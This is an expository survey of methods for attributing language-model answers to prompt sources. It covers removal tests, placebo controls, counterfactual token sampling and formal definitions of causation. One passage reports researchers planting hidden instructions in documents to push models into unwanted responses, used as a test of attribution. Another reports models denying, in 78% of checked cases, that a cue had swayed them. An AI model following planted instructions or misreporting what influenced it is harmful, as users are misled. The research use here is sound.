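Suppose the birth-year sentence gets 0.9 of its credit from the document and 0.1 from the rest of the prompt. The age sentence gets 0.8 from the birth-year sentence, 0.1 directly from the document and 0.1 directly from the rest of the prompt. The document's total credit for the age is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If we counted only direct credit, the document and the rest of the prompt would each have 0.1 and look equally important.

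Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on four models. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and checked whether the credit went evenly to the sentences needed for the solution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also improved results in every deletion test they report, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations with AI agents. Tracing influence step by step, with ContextCite as the scoring method, raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7% for one model.

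After the rescaling in CAGE, a source that made the answer less likely can't be distinguished from an irrelevant one, because both score zero. The credit also always adds up to 1, so the prompt receives all of it even if the model answered from what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

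The methods differ in both what they estimate and what they cost:

| Method | What it estimates | Cost for n sources |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Average removal effect over random subsets | 32 runs or more, growing slowly with n |
| Exact removal | Effect of removing each source alone | n + 1 runs |
| AttriBoT | The same, approximately | Up to 300 times less computing time |
| Sketching algorithm | The same, within a chosen error | Independent of n for long prompts, but with a large constant |
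| Kernel SHAP | Shapley values | A sample of the 2ⁿ subsets |
| C-LIME | Effects close to the full prompt | About 5n to 10n runs |
| CAGE | Influence through earlier output | Underlying method's cost, with earlier output as extra sources |

### Where a linear formula fails

A linear formula gives each source one fixed effect, regardless of which other sources are present, so it must fail when sources interact strongly. The table adds a third case to the earlier ones where either document is enough and where both are required. Here the documents give different dates for an event, and the response under study is "The date is uncertain". The model gives this response if it is given both documents or neither, but if it is given only one, it states that document's date.

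| | Either is enough | Both are required | The documents conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| v(A) and v(B) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| v(A and B) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Linear weight of each document | 3.21 | 3.21 | 0 |
| Removal effect of each, in log-odds | 0.53 | 6.42 | 4.39 |
| LDS of the linear weights | 1.00 | 0.82 | undefined |

The weights come from fitting the formula to all four subsets without a penalty. Like the Shapley values, they are the same in the first two cases. In the third case, each document raises the log-odds when the other is present and lowers them by the same amount when the other is absent. The two effects cancel, so both documents get a weight of zero, even though removing either would change the answer.

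Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets and checking the fit on those, for example with the LDS. In the first case, the LDS would miss the problem, because the formula orders the subsets correctly and so gets a perfect score. Yet the formula predicts that removing A lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.83, when it actually falls from 0.97 to 0.95. Measuring the size of the errors would reveal the poor fit.

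The problem gets worse with more copies. If ten sentences each state the answer, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten, so there is about a 97% chance that all 32 subsets contain at least one copy. The answer would then stay likely for every subset, and ContextCite would have no evidence that any of the ten mattered.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* tests attribution methods by adding near-duplicate passages to prompts and checking whether each method spreads the score across the copies or concentrates it on one. Concentrating the score makes an explanation shorter, but whether it is more accurate depends on how the model used the copies.

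### Why removal tests cannot establish reliance

Lyu and colleagues pointed out that removal tests are partly circular, and ContextCite is a clear example. Its scores are fitted to the results of removals, so its LDS is essentially the accuracy of a regression on new data from the same experiment. A high LDS is a good reason to trust its predictions about removals. Trinh and colleagues describe such tests as assessing whether scores "faithfully reflect context contributions", but the tests can't establish this if "contribution" means what the model relied on.

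The copying model takes its answer from A, so a method that could read this from the model's internal workings would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. These scores would have an LDS of 0.71 on the four subsets. Giving both documents equal scores would be wrong, since the model took nothing from B, but those scores would have a perfect LDS of 1.00 because they better predict what happens when documents are removed.

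The MExGen experiments also show that results can depend on the choice of output measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed scores with six output measures and evaluated them with several of the same measures. Scores generally did best when evaluated with the measure that had produced them. AttriBoT also shows that a model with one billion parameters can closely reproduce the removal effects of one with 70 billion, so a method can do well on a removal test even when it is based on a different model's computation.

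None of this matters to someone who only wants to know which documents can be deleted safely. For someone who wants to know what the model relied on, planting a cause in the input offers a more independent test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make a model give an unwanted response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden text first. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. Each prompt contained only one attack, so the test didn't cover duplicates.

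Even text planted to change a model's answer may not be the true cause of that answer. One attack added text to an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a failure, but they also found that the model refused to discuss the subject even without the attack, so ContextCite may have been right.

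## Why is a large change after removing a source not proof that it was the reason?

Deleting a document from a prompt removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt, moves the remaining text and may leave text that reads oddly. Any of these changes could alter the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a "compound treatment", a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes several changes at once. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients may respond to taking a pill as well as to the drug, so researchers usually give some patients a placebo.

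Similar controls can show whether a source's content changed an answer, but even content that changed the answer may not be the reason for it. The model may have been unable to answer without the source, or it may have given its answer because it rejected what the source said.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing words can leave text unlike anything in a model's training data, which may disrupt its output. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removal produces such text. They had Gemma-2b, a small Google model, classify sentences from film reviews, used attribution methods to rank the words, and removed the top 10% to 50% in several ways. They counted an altered sentence as outside the model's distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of a sample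 of original sentences.

The table shows the results for a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

| What happens to the top-ranked words | Altered sentences outside the distribution |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a symbol for unknown words | 97–100% |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 93–99% |
| Kept, but hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% |
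| Replaced with new words by a second model | 1–11% |

The last row is Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own proposal. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they blank out the 10% of words that it ranks highest and ask the editor for a version that the classifier will label differently. If the label stays the same, they blank out 20%, and so on up to 50%. They consider an attribution method more faithful if fewer changes are needed to flip the label.

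With the instruction-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked similarly under three different editors. The rankings from deleting words, replacing them with symbols and hiding them agreed much less with one another. The attribution method that looked most faithful therefore depended on how the researchers removed the words.

A fluent replacement that turns "a superb film" into "a dreadful film" both removes praise and adds criticism, and the classifier may be responding to either change. The test for abnormal text can also miss abnormal sentences after fine-tuning. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned Gemma to classify reviews, the test counted at most 2.3% of the altered sentences as abnormal, however they removed the words. The model may have learned to handle missing words. But fine-tuning can also weaken the general knowledge of language that makes odd text improbable to the model,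 in which case the low figure is weak evidence that the altered sentences were normal.

Later methods are designed to stay closer to the original input. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to the word vectors, too little to change the prediction, and measures importance by how well the prediction withstands it. Steerling-8B instead has a trained absence baseline, which makes missing tokens familiar to the model. But even an edit that a reader would barely notice can cause problems. *perturber* (2026), a catalog of meaning-preserving edits, notes that a typo can split a familiar word into rare tokens and a layout change can break up a phrase.

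Even deleting a whole document can leave an odd prompt, for instance if a later passage begins "As the report above explains". A simple precaution is to compare the probability the model assigns to the shortened prompt with the probability it assigns to ordinary prompts. If the shortened prompt is unusually improbable, a large effect may only be due to the oddness of the prompt.

### Length, order and format

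Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.90 when a document is in the prompt, and 0.30 after someone deletes the document. The removal effect is 0.60. Now suppose that putting unrelated text of equal length in the document's place gives a probability of 0.70. The effect then has two parts:

effect of having some text there = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

effect of the document's content = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

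Only a third of the change comes from the document's content. The rest might come from the model's tendency to decline to answer when it is given no document. The unrelated text is a placebo control, an edit that has the same form as the test edit but lacks the content of interest. The content's share depends on the scale and is 44% in log-odds, but on both scales the effect of removal is more than twice the effect of the content.

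The substitute text also keeps the other documents in their places. If someone deletes document A instead, document B moves up to first place, and a model that favors whatever comes first may rely on B more than before.

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, as a placebo, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. Without the placebo, the first result would look like a sign of gender bias.

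A placebo edit should be about as large as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Their main method therefore has a language model write a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the test edit. They used it to recheck an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had concluded that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved expressive language, such as exclamations, and the smaller of two models, and none involved gender.

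A control this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tested it where the answer should change. When they swapped the gender terms and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method also detected bias in short biographies. Changing the subject's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of the model choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although this rarely changed the answer.

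Failing such a test doesn't prove that a source had no effect. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, which would make the placebo effect too large and the test too strict. Most of their tests also compare only how far answers move, not in which direction. In one set of hypothetical decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, but this effect didn't pass the test. The test could miss a consistent shift like this because paraphrases that push half the answers up and half down can move them just as far as an edit that pushes nearly all of them up.

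Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used random text as a cruder placebo for worked examples, which made the prompts five to eight times as long. Ovcharov measured how far the examples shifted a model's internal state, then replaced them with random text of the same length. The random text produced 79% as much shift as the examples in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% in Granite 8B.

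The total shift was barely correlated (0.20) with the improvement in a model's accuracy from the examples, but the part left after subtracting the effect of the random text had a correlation of 0.65. This result is only suggestive, because it rests on ten models, and leaving out Granite lowers the second correlation to 0.50. Random text is also unlike anything in training, so it may cause confusion of its own. Ovcharov acknowledges that it differs from real examples in vocabulary and syntax as well as content, and suggests shuffled examples or examples with wrong labels as further controls.

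The best placebo depends on which part of the source is being tested. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether small models that write code can learn from reports of their own errors. It pairs each report with a placebo that has the same structure but none of the useful information. A retry may succeed because it is another attempt, so beating a baseline doesn't show that the report's content helped.

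### Conditions for giving any answer

Some sources are necessary for an answer but don't favor it over the alternatives. A house fire needs oxygen, but an investigator explaining why the house burned down would cite the faulty wire. Philosophers often call the oxygen an enabling condition.

An instruction in a prompt can have a large removal effect on an answer without being the reason the model chose it. Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two options and adds "Reply with A or B only". The model starts its response with "A" with probability 0.60 and with "B" with probability 0.40. Without the instruction, it usually starts with a sentence of explanation, so these probabilities fall to 0.03 and 0.02. The instruction's removal effect on "A" is 0.57, which may be larger than that of any document. But "A" is 1.5 times as likely as "B" with or without the instruction, so the instruction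 did not favor "A" over "B".

The control is to measure the model's preference for one answer over another instead of the probability of a single answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this by subtracting a word's score for the runner-up label from its score for the label the model chose. In the example, the log-odds of "A" against "B" are 0.41 with and without the instruction, so the instruction's contrastive effect is zero.

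Whether a source explains an answer depends on which alternative the answer is compared with. If a user asks for the capital of Germany, the question explains why the model answered "Berlin" and not "Paris", since a question about France would have produced "Paris". A document about German reunification might explain why the model answered "Berlin" and not "Bonn", but the question doesn't. One therefore has to state the alternative before calling a source a mere enabling condition.

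Parts of a prompt can also matter because influence passes through them. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models accounts of ethical disputes, with or without a user's suggestion that the account's author was wrong. They trained a small module to adjust a model's internal state at each token so that the model would behave as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. Then they scored how much each adjustment contributed.

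High scores often fell on the question and on whitespace or punctuation. In Gemma-4-E4B, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens, though an indent gives no reason to blame anyone. Im and colleagues conclude that the model carries much of the suggestion's influence at these positions, so a high score there can mark a place the influence passed through rather than its source.

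### Sources that push the answer the other way

Suppose a user writes "I think the moon is 1,737 kilometers across", and the model replies that this is the moon's radius and that its diameter is 3,475 kilometers. Without the user's remark, the model would have given the diameter and never mentioned 1,737. The remark therefore has a large removal effect on the reply. Someone who saw only the score might think the model had accepted the user's figure, when it had corrected it.

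One way to detect such cases is to reverse the suggestion and see whether the answer shifts with it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five model families this way in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. Each model chose between two options with no added cue, with a cue favoring one option, and with the same cue favoring the other. The cues included a user's preference, a survey result and an emotional appeal.

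In one task, the models had to choose which of two groups of people to save. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, chose old people over young people when it answered without reasoning first.

| Cue from the user | Chose to save old people |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Prefers to save young people | 11% |
| Prefers to save old people | 26% |

Stating a preference for old people made the model less likely to save them. Removing that sentence would raise the rate at which the model saved them by 16 percentage points, but the model was not following the user's wish. Comparing this with the opposite preference separates the effect of mentioning a preference from the effect of which group it favors. Stating either preference lowered the rate by 23.5 points on average, and the choice of group shifted that drop by only 7.5 points in either direction. Most of the influence therefore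 came from mentioning a preference.

Blandfort and colleagues call an effect a backfire if the answer moves against the cue. Averaged over all models and cues, a cue shifted the choice rate by 15.0 points in the task about saving lives, where 17.7% of the statistically significant effects were backfires. The shift was 17.7 points in a test of social stereotypes, with 10.5% backfires, and 12.3 points in a set of everyday dilemmas, with 0.2%. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, about three quarters of the significant effects in the first two tasks were backfires, while for DeepSeek V3.2 the share was never much above 3%.

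In their written reasoning, models often mentioned fairness or discrimination before going against a cue, so they may have been compensating for pressure they treated as improper. But when asked afterward about a sample of these backfires, the models identified the cue and denied that it had affected them in 78% of cases, so their own accounts can't replace the reversed test.

Blandfort and colleagues also used placebos in the first task, replacing a survey in which people preferred to save one group with one in which that group listened to more jazz. In most models tested, relevant cues had more than twice the effect of irrelevant ones. But in Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz survey shifted the log-odds by 2.94 on average, and the survey about saving people by only 1.63. Reversing a cue would not have revealed this by itself, since both versions of the jazz survey also name a group.

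These experiments used forced choices and simple cues, and backfires nearly disappeared in the everyday dilemmas, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot's answers go against a document. But the experiments do show that a large effect can go in either direction, and a score that measures only the size of the change can't distinguish the two.

### Sources that are needed together

When an answer depends on several sources together, as in the example of the film director's birthplace, each of them receives the whole effect.

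Suppose a customer asks whether a washing machine is still under warranty. The prompt contains a receipt with the date of purchase, the warranty terms and a note of today's date. The correct answer has a probability of 0.90 with all three sources and 0.05 if any of them is missing. Each source therefore has a removal effect of 0.85, but none is enough to produce the answer on its own. The effect of removing the receipt doesn't show that the answer depended entirely on the receipt, because removing the terms or the date has the same effect.

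Removing all three sources together in one extra run also lowers the probability by 0.85, so the three scores measure the same change. Running the model with only the receipt confirms this, because the probability stays at 0.05. With more sources, finding out which ones depend on each other may require testing pairs or larger groups.

Removing an instruction such as "Answer yes or no" could change the output as much as removing the receipt. We can distinguish the two by changing each source instead of deleting it. If the receipt shows an earlier date, the warranty may have expired and the answer should change to "no", but rewording the instruction should not change the answer. The date is part of the reason for the answer, though not all of it.

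### Chance in the choice of words

Because a language model usually picks its words at random, two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. If a model answers "Berlin" 60% of the time and "Bonn" 40% of the time, two runs will disagree with this probability:

2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48

Someone who runs the model once with a document and once without it could therefore see the answer change almost half the time, even if the document had no effect.

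Repeating the runs on the unchanged prompt shows how much the output varies by chance, but it can't show whether a larger change is a response to length or wording. Blandfort and colleagues found that their baseline rates moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average between repetitions, far less than the 12 to 18 points caused by the cues. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers for each version of their medical prompts. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than sampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference between their results.

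Another solution is to avoid sampling new answers. Im and colleagues keep a response fixed and compare its next-token probabilities at every position with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They do this for responses written under both prompts, so the comparison doesn't depend only on what the model wrote under one of them. ContextCite also avoids sampling noise by scoring a fixed response.

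### Would this very answer have been different?

Comparing probabilities shows how a document affects a model's answers in general, but a person who received one particular answer may want to know what the model would have answered on that occasion without the document. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" with probability 0.60 when it has the document and 0.30 when it doesn't, and otherwise answers "Bonn". If it had the document and answered "Berlin", the person may want to know whether it would have answered "Bonn" without it.

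Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that running the model again on the changed prompt is the right way to find out. Let x be the original prompt, y its output, x* the changed prompt and y* a possible new output. Beckers calls the following rule the simple semantics:

P(the output would have been y*, given that x produced y) = P(y* | x*)

The original output y doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the words are chosen truly at random, the first run gives no information about what would have happened with a different prompt. The probability of "Berlin" without the document is therefore 0.30.

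Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between intervening, which means changing something and observing new outcomes, and asking a counterfactual question about an outcome that has already occurred. In their view, a rerun is only an intervention. Answering the counterfactual question requires changing the prompt but keeping the random part of the original run the same.

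They separate chance from computation with a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible token t, the program draws a random number U(t) from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the highest total:

log p(t) + U(t)

This gives each token exactly the probability p(t). Once the random numbers are fixed, however, the choice is fully determined. Suppose that in the original run they were 0.20 for "Berlin" and 0.30 for "Bonn":

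| | Total for "Berlin" | Total for "Bonn" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.30 = −0.62 | Berlin |
| Without the document | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 | Bonn |

In this run, the document changed the answer. If the random numbers had been 1.50 and 0.10, the model would have answered "Berlin" with or without the document. Half of the draws that produce "Berlin" with the document also produce it without the document. So if we know only that the model answered "Berlin", the probability that it would have done so without the document is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a simple rerun.

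Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*) save the state of the random number generator for each token and reuse it after editing the text. In their example, a model writes that its favorite color is blue because it is the color of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and use new random numbers, the model generates a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it writes that purple is the color of lavender. Starting from the same random seed is not enough, because an edited input can have a different length, and the random numbers would then go to different tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues work backward from the finished text to random numbers that could have produced it, so they don't need the saved state.

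The drawback of fixing the random numbers is that the result depends on how the program uses them. A different sampler might list the tokens from most to least likely and draw one number between 0 and 1. With the document, "Berlin" comes first, and the sampler picks it for any number below 0.60. Without the document, "Bonn" comes first, and the sampler picks it for any number below 0.70. Every draw that gave "Berlin" with the document would therefore give "Bonn" without it. The answer would certainly have changed, although this sampler gives every answer the same probability as the Gumbel method does.

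Probabilities alone therefore can't settle what would have happened in a particular run. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this and justify their choice of method partly by its long use in research on decision-making. For Beckers, the dependence on details such as how random numbers are generated is a reason to reject the approach. If a program derived its random numbers from the clock, what would have happened with a different prompt could depend on whether we also imagined that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

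The Gumbel method also favors the original answer. Chatzi and colleagues describe a model that chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If changing the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, the model is certain to choose A again. They consider this stability desirable because it keeps the two texts similar. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such methods always raise the probability of the token the model produced. Beckers objects that this is unhelpful for anyone who explains an output by looking for changes that would have altered it.

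For attribution, though, the simple semantics can make chance look like influence. Beckers gives the example of a model that picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the input. The output will almost certainly differ after the prompt is changed, even though the change has no influence. If the random numbers are fixed, the output stays the same, which is the better result here. A user of the simple semantics can reach the same conclusion by comparing reruns on the changed prompt with reruns on the original, since the two sets of outputs will have the same distribution. This comparison is enough for most purposes, and it works with commercial models that don't reveal how they sample. Someone who needs to know about one past answer has to fix the random numbers and defend the choice of sampler.

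### Is dependence all a user needs?

Suppose a document's effect passes all these checks. The shortened prompt is still a normal input for the model, replacing the document with neutral text changes the answer, and the effect is larger than the variation between runs. The document also makes this answer more likely relative to a relevant alternative, and reversing its content reverses the effect. We can then safely conclude that the document's content made the answer more likely than the neutral text would have, given the rest of the prompt. This is a causal finding, but it doesn't show how the model got from the content to the answer.

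For instance, an article about the German parliament might never mention which city is the capital. It could still make "Berlin" more likely by making Germany the topic, after which the model recalls the capital from its training. Replacing it with an article about France might make "Paris" more likely in the same way. The article's effect could pass every check even though the model did not find the answer in it.

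Knowing which documents an answer depends on is enough for a user who is deciding which ones to delete, but people also use attributions to check and correct answers. A reader who opens the article about parliament to check the answer will find nothing relevant there. An editor who corrects an error in a document expects the answer to change accordingly, but it may not if the document only triggered something the model had already learned.

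A defender of dependence can reply that these are also questions about dependence, because we can test whether the model's answer will follow a correction by making the correction and running the model again. This is a good reply and may cover most of what users want to know, but it replaces the original claim with a much more demanding one. The effect of deleting a document doesn't predict the effect of correcting it, so a user who relies on dependence needs to know which changes the testers made and what they put in the document's place.

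## How can a source be used and yet show no effect when removed?

Removing a source can have almost no effect even though the model used it, because something else in the prompt or the model may take its place. Lawyers and philosophers face the same problem when they try to establish what caused a death or a fire.

The but-for test is a common starting point for deciding what caused an outcome. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Removing a source and rerunning the model applies this test to a prompt.

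The but-for test has two well-known weaknesses. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a version in which both rocks hit at once. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are at work and each would have been enough alone. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a version in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's can reach it. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and keeps a backup from acting. In both versions, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause.

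Sometimes the backup never starts. In an example from *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee's shot caused the death, although the victim would have died without it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution begins by describing a situation with variables and equations. For the version in which Suzy's rock arrives first, each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

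Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)

Bottle breaks = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

In Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. X can be one variable or several.

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not happen if we set X to x′ and held every variable in W at its actual value.
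- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The definition also lets us hold a backup at its actual value. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold "Billy hits" at 0 and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever Billy does, even if we hold other variables at their actual values.

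If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time, the equation is "bottle breaks = Suzy throws ∨ Billy throws". The bottle still breaks if only one of them throws, but not if neither does. Only the two throws together are a cause, and Halpern calls each throw part of a cause.

Earlier versions of the definition also let us set other variables to values they never had, so too many things qualified as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have made the difference if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

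### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

A rival approach from legal theory is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Hart and Honoré proposed and Wright developed. Under the test, as stated in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

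If the rocks hit at once, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each sufficient alone. The NESS test therefore counts each throw as a cause, while Halpern's definition counts only the two together.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". If Suzy's rock arrives first, one could argue that Billy's throw was sufficient too, since it would have broken the bottle. Beckers answers that a set is sufficient only if it fixes the outcome through the equation that directly determines it, and that longer causal chains must be built from such steps. The bottle's equation contains hits, not throws, and Billy's rock did not hit, so no chain leads from his throw to the broken bottle.

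The NESS test and Halpern's 2015 definition both have trouble with sources that add to one another. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Neither test counts Jane's dose as a cause or part of one, because Julie's dose is enough to kill Bob and withholding it would have saved him. But if Julie could only have halved her dose, not withheld it, Halpern's definition counts Jane's dose as part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on what else Julie could have done.

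Suppose document A gives a hint that supplies half of what a model needs to answer a question, and document B states the answer outright. Removing A has no effect while B is intact, or if we delete B, because A alone isn't enough. But if we cut B down to a hint that supplies the other half, the model needs A to answer. Whether A counts as a cause of the original answer therefore depends on which edits to B we allow, even though the model processed the same prompt in the same way.

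### Two programs with the same behavior

To define precisely the model that combines two documents and the model that copies from one, let A = 1 if document A contains the answer, B = 1 if document B does, and Y = 1 if the program gives the answer.

The joint reader reads both documents together and answers if at least one of them contains the answer:

Y = A ∨ B

The sequential reader opens A first, and opens B only if A lacks the answer. It has one more variable, R, which is 1 if the program finds the answer in B:

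R = B ∧ ¬A

Y = A ∨ R

Both programs give the same output on all four inputs:

| A | B | R (sequential reader only) | Y (both programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both documents contain the answer, as in the last row. In the joint reader, setting only one of A and B to 0 leaves Y at 1 because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 makes Y = 0. By Halpern's definition, only A and B together are a cause.

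In the sequential reader, R is 0 because the program never opened B. If we hold R at 0 and set A to 0, then Y = 0, so A is a cause. If we set B to 0, Y stays at 1 because A is still 1, whether or not we hold R at 0, so B is not a cause. The pair is not a cause either, because a cause must be minimal and A is enough without B.

| When both documents contain the answer | Joint reader | Sequential reader |
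|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | none | none |
| Causes by Halpern's definition | A and B together | A |
| Causes by Beckers's version of the NESS test | A, and also B | A |
| Removal effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The last two rows have to be the same for both programs, because the programs give the same output for every input and any method that satisfies implementation invariance must then give them identical scores. Such a method therefore cannot show which documents a program read. Equal scores for A and B are wrong for the sequential reader, which never opened B, and giving all the credit to A is wrong for the joint reader.

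Even replacing A's answer with a different one may not reveal which documents a program opened. A program could open both documents and still print A's answer whenever they disagree. Its output would match the sequential reader's for every possible text, so only a record of the opened files would distinguish the two. That record would not show that the program relied on B, because B's text could not have changed the output once A contained an answer.

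*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that works like the sequential reader. It rejects every woman and checks the credit of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. A man with bad credit would also have been refused, and so would a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. SHAP divides the responsibility roughly equally between the two. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore the cause by Halpern's definition. SHAP's explanation suggests that Alice should improve her credit, but the bank would still refuse her if she did.

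### Which variables belong in the equations?

Halpern's definition distinguishes the two readers only because the sequential reader's equations include R. Without R, the sequential reader's equations would be the same as the joint reader's, and only the pair would be a cause.

Adding variables can also change the verdict on the joint reader. Suppose it records whether it found the answer only in A, only in B, or in both, and the record shows "both". If we hold "only in A" and "only in B" at 0 and remove the answer from A, "both" becomes 0 and the program gives no answer. A is now a cause by itself, and so is B. Halpern discusses the same change in an example of a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match, and defends the result. On that view, including these variables means that we care how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently.

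In another of Halpern's examples, a lamp has three switches, each with three positions. The lamp is on whenever at least two switches are in the same position, or equivalently, whenever at least one position is unused. If two switches match and the third differs, the third seems irrelevant to a lamp that detects matches but may be a cause for a lamp that detects unused positions, even though the lamp's equation is the same in both cases.

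A short program has an obvious list of variables, but a language model has billions of internal values and no agreed way to group them into variables. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained classifier as the causal model, with the input features as possible causes and the layers in between as intermediate variables. The definition can then be applied, but a layer is usually too coarse a variable to show whether the model took an answer from A or B.

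Searching for the right variables to hold fixed also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with every variable. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, so they average over randomly chosen sets instead. This method handled roughly 73 to 145 variables within an hour of computation, and it identified the correct cause 85% of the time with up to 89 variables. The method needs a causal model to sample from, and nobody has one for a large language model at the level of individual documents.

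When the route is unknown, Dyrkolbotn proposes that by default we regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. For documents, this means presuming that both A and B contributed until someone shows that the model skipped one. This is a reasonable way to avoid dismissing a source too early, but in the sequential reader it would wrongly count B as a contributor until someone examined the program.

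### Backup components in language models

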